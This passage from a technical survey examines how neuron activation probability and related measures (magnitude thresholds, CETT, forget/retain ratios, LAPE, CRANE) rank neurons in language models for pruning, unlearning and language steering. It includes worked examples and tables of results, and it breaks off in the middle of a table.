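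Removing the same neurons' positive values did more damage than removing their negative ones. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that the positive side carries most of the information overall. Counting positive gate values is therefore a reasonable approximation for many neurons, but it can badly underrate a small group that the model's grammar depends on.

### Neurons that work by subtracting

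Case studies of single neurons show how a negative activation can help a prediction. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points away from the word "again". On tokens such as "once", where "again" could plausibly come next, the gate value is slightly negative and the second value is positive. The activation is therefore negative, which reverses the output vector and makes "again" more likely. Neither way of counting would include this case, because the gate value and the activation are both below zero.

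In another of Gerstner and Schütze's examples, a neuron promotes the word "when" by subtracting its output vector, because its gate value is positive and its second value is strongly negative. A count of positive gate values would include the tokens where this happens, but a count of positive activations would leave them out. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be easy to interpret and didn't remove them to measure the effect, so the examples show what negative activations can do but not how common such neurons are.

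A neuron can also play different roles when its activation is positive and when it is negative. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a gated neuron whose activation is 2.76 on code containing comparison and negation operators and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". Activation probability would count the first activation but not the second, which is larger in magnitude. If the neuron's sign were flipped, it would count only the second.

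Some researchers now treat a neuron's positive and negative sides as separate units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to its top predictions and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions. Each neuron's label ends in a plus or minus sign showing which side was active. Of the 23 labels, 13 end in a minus sign, so a count of positive activations would miss the activity of more than half of these neurons. We would also expect a nearly even split if the sign were arbitrary, although 23 hand-picked neurons are too few to test this.

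One of the 13, in layer 23, activates negatively when the model is about to name a state capital. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 similar questions. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

For a gated neuron, a change of sign can still mark a real difference between tokens. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested 175 concepts and found that the signs of SwiGLU activations carry readable information about which concept a token belongs to. But calling one sign "firing" and the other "not firing" is arbitrary.

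### Attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots left frequency out when they scored attention neurons, which have no activation function. If such a neuron's values are spread symmetrically around zero, its activation probability is 50% regardless of their size.

The sign-flip proof also applies to attention heads. Reversing the signs of a neuron's value weights and output weights leaves the head's output unchanged but turns p into 1 − p. Any rotation of a head's neurons also leaves the output unchanged if the output weights undergo the matching rotation. The rotated neurons are different mixtures of the old ones, so which neurons are active on a token depends on the rotation chosen. Pochinkov and Schoots tried changing these weights to separate a head's functions more cleanly, but it made little difference to their results.

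They observed that most attention neurons have a sharp peak of values at zero, often with a long tail or a second peak. It could therefore still be sensible to count these neurons as inactive when their values are close to zero, but not whenever their values are negative.

### Thresholds on size

The simplest repair is to say that a neuron fires when the absolute value of its activation exceeds a threshold, such as 0.1. A flipped neuron then fires on the same tokens as before, and large negative activations count as firing. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, call this a "quick fix" for functions like SiLU and object that a single threshold for all layers is hard to choose.

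*Efficient LLM Inference Using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* (Federici, Belli and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of threshold on Mistral-7B, whose gated neurons almost never have activations of exactly zero. Each kind kept half of the activations on average and set the rest to zero. A single threshold for the whole model worked poorly because it removed too many activations in the early layers, where they are much smaller. A separate threshold for each layer worked much better, and so did keeping the largest half of a layer's activations on each token.

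If a rule keeps a fixed share of a layer's neurons on every token, such as half, the layer's average activation probability is 50% by definition. The count can still rank neurons within the layer, but it can't show whether one layer is more active than another. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) lets the number of active neurons vary by keeping the largest activations on a token until their absolute values add up to a chosen fraction of the total. Gemma 3 models could lose more of their full activations than of their gate values before performance fell, which suggests that the full activation is the better guide to which neurons are contributing to the layer's output.

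Zhang and colleagues set the threshold by how much error it causes in the layer's output. They say that a neuron is active on a token if its contribution, a(x)·v, is longer than a threshold ε. They then measure the error from skipping all the inactive neurons:

CETT(x) = length of the sum of the skipped contributions ÷ length of the layer's full output

CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". The researcher chooses a limit on CETT, such as 0.2, and searches in each layer for the largest threshold ε that keeps CETT within that limit. Flipping or rescaling a neuron doesn't change the result, because a(x)·v stays the same.

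Suppose a layer has five neurons whose contributions on a token are at right angles to one another and have lengths 10, 3, 1, 1 and 0.5. The full output has length 10.5. Skipping the three smallest contributions removes a vector of length 1.5, for a CETT of 0.14. Skipping the four smallest removes a vector of length 3.4, for a CETT of 0.32. With a limit of 0.2, ε can be anywhere between 1 and 3, and two neurons count as active. If the three smallest contributions all pointed in the same direction, skipping them would give a CETT of 0.23, above the limit. Whether a small contribution is negligible therefore depends on the contributions of the layer's other neurons.

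Zhang and colleagues could skip about 70% of LLaMA-2 7B's neurons on each token, using a CETT of 0.2, with a loss of only about 1% in performance. Luo and colleagues found that CETT gave lower perplexity than using a single threshold or keeping a fixed number of neurons, when each method skipped the same share of neurons.

Zero may not be the best threshold even for ReLU. Luo and colleagues chose the CETT limit that raised perplexity by 1%. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, this limit counted 61% fewer neurons as active than a threshold of zero did. Most of the activations above zero were therefore so weak that removing them barely affected the model's performance.

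CETT still requires a choice of how much error to allow, and the same error in a layer's output can affect predictions a lot or a little. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar objection to thresholds that remove a fixed percentage of activations, because they ignore the damage from removing particular neurons. Both kinds of threshold are also meant to save computation by skipping different neurons on each token. Pruning removes a neuron for every token, so the threshold that works best for skipping may not give the best ranking for pruning.

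### How the threshold changes a ranking

Suppose a layer has three gated neurons with the following activations:

- Neuron Q has an activation of 0.05 on 80% of tokens and −0.05 on 20%. Its output vector has length 1.
- Neuron R has an activation of −4 on 30% of tokens, 0.05 on 10% and −0.05 on 60%. Its output vector has length 1.
- Neuron S has an activation of 0.5 on 40% of tokens and −0.05 on 60%. Its output vector has length 4.

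| What counts as firing | Q | R | S | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 0 | 80% | 10% | 40% | Q |
| Activation above 0, after flipping R's sign | 80% | 90% | 40% | R |
| Absolute activation above 0.1 | 0% | 30% | 40% | S |
| Absolute activation above 1 | 0% | 30% | 0% | R |
| Contribution longer than 1 | 0% | 30% | 40% | S |

With the usual threshold of zero, a researcher would prune R first and keep Q, whose contributions are never longer than 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 on absolute activation ranks S first and Q last. Raising that threshold to 1 drops S into a tie with Q for last place. Measuring the whole contribution puts S first again, because its output vector is four times as long as the others.

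Even that ranking is debatable, because every contribution above the threshold still counts the same, whatever its length. On tokens where the neurons count as firing, R's contributions have length 4 and S's have length 2. Averaged over all tokens, R contributes a vector of length 1.24 and S one of length 0.92.

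## Neurons that fire on almost every token

Suppose a ReLU neuron has an activation of exactly 3 on every token. Its activation probability is 100%, so a researcher who prunes by frequency would remove it last. But the neuron always adds the same vector, 3v, to the layer's output, where v is the neuron's output weight vector. The researcher could delete the neuron, add 3v to the layer's constant vector b, and get exactly the same predictions. If the model has no b, adding one takes almost no extra memory or compute.

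Suppose a neuron with output vector v has an activation of 3 on every token. Its measured importance depends on the type of ablation. Mean ablation replaces 3 with 3, which changes nothing, while zero ablation removes 3v from every token. The later layers were trained with that vector present, so if v is long, removing it could raise the loss sharply and make the neuron look vital.

A neuron might instead have an activation of 1 on half of the tokens and 5 on the other half. Later layers can use this neuron to distinguish the two halves, which they could not do with a constant activation.

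| Measure | Always 3 | Either 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute activation (I_abs) | 3 | 3 |
| Root mean square (I_rms) | 3 | 3.6 |
| Standard deviation (I_std) | 0 | 2 |

Only the standard deviation gives the constant neuron a score of zero, in line with mean ablation. When researchers prune by zero ablation, as Pochinkov and Schoots do, the model loses each pruned neuron's constant contribution as well as its information. They could prevent the first loss by adding each pruned neuron's average contribution to b.

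### The entropy of the on/off signal

A researcher can also use the count of firings to measure how unpredictable a neuron's state is. If the neuron fires with probability p, the entropy of its on/off signal, in bits, is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

| Activation probability | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
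| 100% | 0 bits |

A neuron that fires on 99% of tokens has the same entropy score as one that fires on 1%, because its state is just as easy to guess. For the same reason, flipping a gated neuron's sign doesn't change its entropy.

But the entropy of the on/off signal ignores how strongly a neuron fires, just as activation probability does. The neuron whose activation is always 3 and the neuron whose activation is either 1 or 5 both have an entropy of zero, because both are always on. The on/off signal carries at most one bit per token, while an always-on neuron with 16 equally common activations could carry four.

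Liao, Quétu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Unstructured Pruning Reduce the Depth in Deep Neural Networks?*, use this entropy to find whole layers that they can remove from image classifiers. They treat it as an indicator of how much a neuron uses the bend in the ReLU function at zero, not as a measure of the information passing through a layer. Neurons that never fire and neurons that always fire both leave the bend unused. They can delete a neuron that never fires, while the activation of one that always fires is w·x + β, a linear function of its input.

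If every neuron in a layer is either always off or always on, the layer is linear. Liao and colleagues can then merge it with the next one, because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. They removed individual weights in rounds, taking more from layers with low average entropy and small weights. After pruning 98.4% of the weights in ResNet-18, an image classifier with ReLU neurons, they could remove 3 of 17 layers. Accuracy on a set of small photographs was 93.12%, compared with 92.10% for the unpruned network. Pruning the same share of weights by size alone made no layer removable. On a harder set of images, the entropy method removed five layers, but accuracy fell from 41.88% to 37.44%.

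Some of the removable layers contained always-on neurons, so a search for silent neurons alone would have missed those layers. A ranking by activation probability would have put the always-on neurons at the top. Liao and colleagues could remove these neurons only because the next layer took over their linear function, and deleting them without that step could have done a lot of harm.

### Linear neurons in language models

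The same trick is less useful in a transformer. Replacing one always-on ReLU neuron with a linear step saves nothing, because the step needs the same input weights and output vector. One square matrix can replace many such neurons, but for token vectors of 4,096 numbers, that matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, as many as the input weights and output vectors of 2,048 neurons. Merging therefore makes a layer smaller only if more than 2,048 of its neurons are always on.

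Firing on every token doesn't make a GELU or gated neuron linear. GELU curves for small positive inputs, so a GELU neuron is nearly linear only if its inputs stay well above zero. A gated neuron multiplies two values that both depend on the token, so its activation isn't a linear function of the input even if both values are always positive.

Not every layer has neurons that fire on nearly every token. In T5-Base's first layer, the most active neurons fired on only about half of the tokens. Researchers have studied always-on units more closely in sparse autoencoders, where they are a well-known puzzle.

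### Dense features in sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder limits how many features can be active at once, so a feature that fires on nearly every token is unexpected. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured firing frequencies in more than 600 autoencoders trained on several language models. In a typical autoencoder, 0.02% to 0.04% of features fired on more than 90% of inputs, or about three to seven features out of 16,384. The highest share was 10.18%, in an autoencoder for a Pythia model.

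The highest firing frequencies depended strongly on the autoencoder's design. In four designs, the most frequent feature typically fired on at least 99% of inputs. In TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each token, it typically fired on about 60%. Some of this difference may come from the training settings. Zhang and Wang note that many of their "gated" autoencoders had more active features per input than the model's activations had dimensions, so they were hardly sparse.

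Features that nearly always fire are also hard to interpret. In a common test, a language model predicts from a feature's description whether the feature will fire on new text. Zhang and Wang point out that this doesn't work for features that fire on almost every text. They instead had the language model rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest average share of total activation, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared features with similar firing frequencies, so frequency alone doesn't explain it.

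Researchers disagree about whether to keep frequent features. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) tried to eliminate them by changing the training penalty. A commenter objected that the features might represent real signals that are present on most tokens. If so, splitting them into rarer features could make the autoencoder look more interpretable while describing the model less accurately.

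Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this possibility in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They counted a feature as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. They took the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, and removed all the directions that the dense features represented. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new autoencoder learned dense features again. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations and aren't just an accident of training.

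However, the individual features are less stable than the signal they describe. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that autoencoders with different random starting weights find the same set of dense directions but divide it into different features. Most dense features also come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. An autoencoder feature can't be negative, so it takes two features to represent a signal that can be positive or negative. If the signal is positive on 60% of tokens and negative on the other 40%, one feature fires on 60% of tokens and the other on 40%, even though the signal is present on all of them.

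Sun and colleagues identified what some of the dense features do. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. It makes sense for the position features to fire often, since a model always needs information about the current token's place in the sentence.

In a late layer, 40% of the dense features were closely aligned with directions that have little direct effect on the model's choice of next token. One pair of these features helped control the model's confidence. When Sun and colleagues replaced the signal along that pair's direction with a constant, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they also stopped the model from rescaling its activations in response. Some of the others had almost no effect on confidence when removed.

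This is good evidence that a frequent feature can be useful, but not that frequent features are generally important. The retraining test shows that the signals exist but doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on them. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones.

### Massive activations

Removing features one at a time can give misleading results about which ones matter. In the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens, often including the first in a text, have enormous activations in a few dimensions, which researchers call massive activations. Tokens with these activations attract attention from other tokens, largely regardless of the text's content.

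Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in a layer's activations along a single direction. They trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting weights, and ranked the features by how much zero-ablating each one raised the loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another autoencoder, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. We'd instead expect the features that a model depends on most to reappear more reliably than others.

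Delisle and Tan explain this by cancellation. An autoencoder can represent the dominant direction with a single feature or with several features that are each mostly perpendicular to it. Suppose two features lie 80° from the direction, on opposite sides of it. To produce a vector of length 1 along the direction, each must contribute a vector of length 2.9, and their perpendicular parts cancel. Removing both features leaves an error of length 1, but removing just one leaves an error of length 2.9, so each feature seems more important than the signal they jointly represent.

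To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature's contribution. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the original increase in loss. Training the autoencoders without the dominant direction raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 features with a match from 5.5% to 73%. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation did not raise this share, which was 4%.

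Mean ablation can also mislead when a signal is nearly constant at each position in the text but differs between positions. Delisle and Tan replaced the models' activations along the dominant direction with either their overall average or their average at the same position.

| Model | Original loss | Overall average | Average for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
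| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

In Llama, the signal carries almost no information beyond the token's position, yet replacing it with its overall average badly damages the model. The same could happen with a neuron that has a huge activation on the first token and a small constant one everywhere else. Its standard deviation would be high, and mean ablation would make it look vital, even though a fixed value for each position could replace it.

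Always-on features are not the main cause of these misleading rankings. In GPT-2, about 63 features aligned with the dominant direction were active on each token with very large activations (1.4% of tokens), but only about 3 were active on an ordinary token, so at most a few could have been always on. In Qwen, about 27 were active on an ordinary token, so more of them may fire often.

### From features to neurons

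The frequencies of autoencoder features are weak evidence of how often neurons fire. Autoencoder training limits feature activity, and the number of dense features depends on the autoencoder's design. Retraining the autoencoder also changes its features, even though the language model's neurons stay the same. Findings about pairs of opposite features don't apply to gated neurons, because one gated neuron can represent both signs.

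Cancellation could affect neurons too, since two output vectors can have opposing sideways parts, as two features can, but it may be less common among neurons. When Delisle and Tan penalised large activations in GPT-2's autoencoders, the share of top features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Penalties on large weights might similarly discourage a language model from using neurons that mostly cancel each other out.

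Massive activations come partly from neurons in early feed-forward layers, which write them into the residual stream. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the output of Llama-3.1-8B's second feed-forward layer, the loss rose from 2.600 to 10.910. Removing a random direction had no measurable effect. If a neuron wrote this signal only on the first token of each 128-token text, its activation probability would be 0.8%. Pruning by frequency could remove that neuron early and ruin the model, while keeping a neuron whose activation is always 3.

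## Comparing a neuron's activation probability between two kinds of text

Comparing a neuron's activation probability on two kinds of text, such as code and prose, keeps neurons that fire on every token from standing out, because their probability is the same on both. Most uses of activation probability in language models rely on this kind of comparison, to find neurons either for a skill that the model should lose or for a particular language. However, the comparison measures selectivity, and a selective neuron isn't necessarily important.

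### The forget/retain ratio

If importance means activation probability and the small constant ε in the denominator is negligible, the forget/retain score of Pochinkov and Schoots becomes

score = P(neuron fires | forget text) ÷ P(neuron fires | retain text)

Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities a likelihood ratio. A neuron that fires on 6% of code tokens and 2% of prose tokens has a ratio of 3. If half of all tokens are code, a firing means the odds are 3 to 1 that the current token is code, a probability of 75%. If only 10% of tokens are code, roughly the share in the Pile, the probability is 25%. The ratio measures how strongly a firing indicates one kind of text, not how much the firing changes the model's output.

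The ratio can be much higher for neurons that rarely fire on prose. A neuron that fires on half of the prose tokens can't score above 2, even if it fires on every code token, while one that fires on 0.1% of prose tokens can score up to 1,000. A neuron that never fires on either text scores zero, so pruning by the ratio removes it last, whereas ordinary pruning by frequency would remove it first.

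For the neurons that activate least often, the ranking depends mostly on ε. The table shows three invented neurons, each measured on 100,000 tokens of code and 100,000 of prose.

| Neuron | Firings on code | Firings on prose | Score, ε = 0.01 | Score, ε = 0.0001 | Score, ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 30,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Uncommon | 500 | 10 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 49.5 |
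| Very rare | 5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 50.0 |

Each value of ε puts a different neuron first. With the smallest, the top neuron fired on only five of 200,000 tokens. Even a single firing on code and none on prose would give a score of 10, higher than the common neuron's. A neuron that fires on 1 token in 100,000 of either text, and so isn't selective at all, has a 23% chance of firing at least once in the code sample and never in the prose sample.

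A larger ε prevents this, but it pushes the scores of rare neurons towards zero, as if they were specialised in prose. Adding the same constant to both counts would push those scores towards 1, which means no preference. With 10 firings added to each count, the very rare neuron scores 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5, the common one still scores 6.0 and the uncommon one scores 25.5.

Pochinkov and Schoots used mean absolute activation in the ratio for their main results. The largest OPT model's accuracy had fallen by 5% on general text when it had fallen by about 35% on code. An 80% drop on code came with a 20% drop on general text. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, so a neuron's score depends on the comparison text as well as on the skill. These results show that comparing two datasets can locate neurons that a skill depends on, but they don't show that activation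 probability is the best measure to compare.

### MANU and the comparison of images with text

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended the ratio to models that read both images and text. They wanted to make such a model forget facts about invented people. Existing methods often removed a fact from the model's answers about a picture but left it in the answers to text-only questions. Their method, MANU, therefore scores neurons by how differently they behave on the two kinds of input. Its frequency term is

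I_freq = |N_multi − N_text| ÷ (N_multi + N_text + ε)

N_multi is the number of inputs with images on which the neuron fires, and N_text is the number of text-only inputs. A neuron fires if the absolute value of its activation is above a threshold τ, so large negative activations also count.

Despite its name, this term gives almost no information about how often a neuron fires. A neuron that fires 300 times on image inputs and 100 times on text scores 0.5, and so does one that fires three times on images and once on text. A neuron that fires on every input scores zero if there are as many image inputs as text inputs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) uses the same formula, a difference divided by a sum, for its class selectivity index, which compares a neuron's average activation on the class of images that activates it most with its average on all the other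 classes.

The term can also miss the neurons that matter most for forgetting. A neuron that fires whenever the text is about one of the invented people, equally often with and without a picture, has a frequency term of zero.

MANU adds this frequency term to three others, based on mean absolute activation, root mean square and spread. It then divides the total on the text to forget by the total on the text to retain. The spread term has no upper limit and grows with the scale of the neuron's activations, but the other three can't exceed 1. A neuron with a spread term of 5 and 0.5 for each of the others has a total of 6.5. Raising its frequency term to the maximum would increase that total by 8%.

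In one test, the researchers tried to make the model LLaVA-1.5-7B forget 10% of the invented people. Pruning 2% of neurons lowered its accuracy on those people from 49.15% to 38.36%, and on the people it should remember from 46.68% to 44.89%. Pruning 10% lowered accuracy to 34.81% and 34.22%, so it fell nearly as much for the people the model should remember. Liu and colleagues mainly compared MANU with other unlearning methods, which tests the combined score but doesn't show whether the frequency term helps.

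### Language activation probability entropy

With more than two kinds of text, a single ratio is no longer enough. Tang and colleagues instead use entropy to find neurons that fire mainly in one or two languages. Their method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), has five steps:

1. Measure each neuron's activation probability in every language, counting positive gate values if the neuron has a gate.
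2. Divide each probability by the neuron's total over all languages, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares, −Σ s·ln(s), where s is the share for one language.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.
5. Assign a neuron to each language in which its activation probability exceeds a threshold, and discard it if there is no such language.

The threshold is the 95th percentile of activation probabilities across all neurons and languages. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, it was 0.515. The table shows the method applied to five invented neurons, with an entropy cut-off of 0.7 and a threshold of 50%.

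| Neuron | English | French | Japanese | Shares | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent specialist | 8% | 8% | 64% | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.64 | Japanese |
| Rare specialist | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.64 | Discarded by the threshold |
| Purer specialist | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | 0.06 | Discarded by the threshold |
| Shared | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | English and French |
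| Always on | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | Discarded by its entropy |

The first two neurons have the same entropy, although one fires 800 times as often as the other, because dividing by the total removes all information about overall frequency. The threshold restores some of that information. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a version of LAPE, explains that without the threshold, mostly inactive neurons would trivially get a low entropy.

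However, the threshold can exclude very language-specific neurons. The purer specialist fires 200 times as often in Japanese as in the other languages, but LAPE discards it because it fires on only 20% of Japanese tokens. In LLaMA-2 70B, a neuron had to fire on more than half of the tokens in some language to qualify, which a neuron for a particular Japanese verb ending could never do.

A neuron's entropy also depends on which languages the researcher compares. If the researcher adds Chinese and the frequent specialist fires on 64% of Chinese tokens, its entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.04, although the neuron hasn't changed.

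Tang and colleagues tested LAPE in 2024 by setting the activations of the neurons it selected to zero. In LLaMA-2 7B, this raised perplexity mainly in the language associated with those neurons. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons did not have this effect, and zeroing neurons selected by a version of LAPE based on average activation did more damage to other languages.

They also had GPT-4 grade LLaMA-2 70B's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46. Removing the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50, but it also lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29. The Spanish score fell more than the Vietnamese score did when they removed the Vietnamese neurons (from 3.70 to 2.74).

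LAPE found only 836 neurons for English in that model, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer specialised neurons for its main language. Alternatively, many neurons essential to English may also fire on other languages, which would make their entropy too high for LAPE to select them.

### Selective neurons that don't matter

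Comparing a neuron with itself on two datasets does have one real advantage. For a ReLU neuron, the removal effect on each dataset is the activation probability times the average effect per firing. Dividing one by the other gives

removal effect on forget text ÷ removal effect on retain text = (ratio of activation probabilities) × (ratio of average effects per firing)

The last factor is 1 if a neuron's firing matters as much on one kind of text as on the other. This assumption is weaker than the one behind ordinary pruning by frequency, which is that firings matter equally across different neurons. The ratio can therefore be exact even for a neuron that fires weakly on both kinds of text.

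But an accurate ratio doesn't show how large the effects are. Removing one neuron might raise the loss by 0.06 on code and 0.01 on prose, while removing another might raise it by 0.00006 and 0.00001. Both neurons have a ratio of 6, but only removing the first would do much to make the model forget how to code. LAPE also cannot select a neuron that every language depends on equally, however important it is, because such a neuron has the highest possible entropy.

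*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that removing a selective unit from an image classifier sometimes lowers accuracy on a different class from the one the unit was selective for, and that accuracy on other classes can rise to compensate.

A neuron can also be selective for something other than what the researcher meant to test. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* applied LAPE to the same sentences in their usual script and in Latin letters. For Hindi, the two versions gave almost entirely different sets of neurons. Across languages, the overlap was typically below 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, except for Spanish, which already uses Latin letters. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the sets much less. Many "Hindi neurons" may therefore respond to Hindi's script. In intervention experiments, the model's generated text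 depended most on the neurons that stayed the same when the surface form changed.

Some selectivity doesn't require training. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, used a ratio of mean absolute activations to choose neurons for different subjects in the language model Mistral 7B and for different classes in an image classifier. They repeated this with untrained copies of both models, which had random weights, and measured how much the sets of neurons for each pair of subjects or classes overlapped. The overall pattern of overlaps was similar in the trained and untrained models, though its strength differed.

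Neurons in an untrained model can be selective even though the model has no skills for them to contribute to. Different texts contain different tokens, and even random input weights produce different activations for different tokens. For example, if the sum going into an untrained ReLU neuron is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.5 on code and −0.5 on prose, the neuron fires on 69% of code tokens and 31% of prose tokens, a ratio of 2.2. The same random neurons would also tend to be selected on two medical datasets, because the datasets share vocabulary.

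After training, sets for unrelated subjects usually overlapped less, while those for related subjects, such as different collections of medical papers, overlapped as much as before or more. Pochinkov and colleagues regard the similarity as weak evidence that some useful structure is already present before training, though similar input data could also explain much of it. They tried only one set of random weights per model. They did not measure activation probability, but the reasoning applies equally well to it.

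### Removing language neurons

The most direct challenge to LAPE is *CRANE* (Le and Li, January 2026). Le and Li argue that a neuron is specific to a language only if the model needs it more for that language than for others. They work backwards through the layers from the model's output, dividing a fixed total of "relevance" among the neurons. They repeat this for many texts in each language, then calculate the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance, which is high when a few texts have extreme values. They choose neurons with high kurtosis in the target language, set their outputs to zero, and test the model.

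The table shows LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. LAPE, CRANE and random selection each removed the same number of neurons for a given language.

| Method | Language of the neurons | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% | – |
| LAPE | English | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% | 0.001 |
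| LAPE | Chinese | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 0.034 |
| LAPE | Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% | 0.000 |
| CRANE | English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% | 0.333 |
| CRANE | Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.078 |
| CRANE | Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% | 0.475 |
| Random | English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 0.127 |
| Random | Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 0.153 |
| Random | Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 0.060 |

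Removing the neurons LAPE selected never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points, and removing the Vietnamese neurons raised accuracy in Vietnamese. Removing random neurons hurt accuracy more in all nine comparisons. This may be because LAPE leaves out neurons that fire equally in every language, while a random set includes many of them. Those shared neurons could easily matter more for answering multiple-choice questions.

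CRANE's sets did far more damage, but the damage was not always greatest in the target language. Its Chinese set lowered the model's scores by 1.6 points in Chinese, 2.1 in English and 3.8 in Vietnamese. LangSpec-F1, Le and Li's measure of success, was 0.078 for that set and 0.153 for the random set.

LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of "precision" and "recall". Precision is the drop in the target language's score divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in another language. Recall is the drop in the target language's score divided by its original score. For English, CRANE's neurons were almost as selective as the random set, with a precision of 0.55 against 0.53. CRANE's higher score came almost entirely from recall, because its neurons mattered more. It was clearly more selective than random choice only for Vietnamese, with a precision of 0.58 against 0.38. CRANE was therefore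 better at finding important neurons than at finding language-specific ones.

On open-ended questions, removing LAPE's neurons again had little effect. Scores for Chinese and Vietnamese rose slightly when Le and Li removed the neurons for those languages. This conflicts with the large drops that Tang and colleagues found, but they used the 70-billion-parameter model. Le and Li's smaller model scored only 1.9 to 3.2 out of 10 before any neurons were removed, so its scores had less room to fall.

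*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates LAPE more favourably, but also finds a better method. This method compares the full distribution of a neuron's gate values in each language, including negative ones, and selects the neuron if the distributions for one group of languages overlap little with those for the rest. It can detect a neuron whose gate value is always about 1 in English and about 5 in Japanese, which LAPE misses because the neuron fires on every token in both languages.

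The researchers tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B by replacing each selected neuron's gate value with its average over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, replacing the neurons selected by the new method did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron as replacing those selected by LAPE. Replacing LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect, while replacing the new method's raised the loss on English by 1.47.

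Chinese was again the exception. LAPE's Chinese neurons raised the loss by 0.33, and the new method's by only 0.01. But 232 neurons that the new method assigned to both Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The model seems to handle much of its Chinese with neurons it also uses for Japanese, so a search for neurons specific to Chinese misses them. This might also help explain CRANE's poor result for Chinese, since Le and Li didn't include Japanese.

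### Steering a model's language

LAPE has worked better when researchers use the neurons it identifies to change which language a model writes in. Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language, which increased LLaMA-2 70B's rate of answering in Indonesian from 40% to 99% and in Vietnamese from 60% to 97%.

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with 21 languages. They asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions such as "Where are you from?" in one language and tried to make it answer in another. They suppressed the neurons identified with LAPE for the first language and added each target-language neuron's average activation to its current value.

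| Intervention | Lowest 1% by entropy | Lowest 5% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the target language's neurons | 30.5% | 43.3% |
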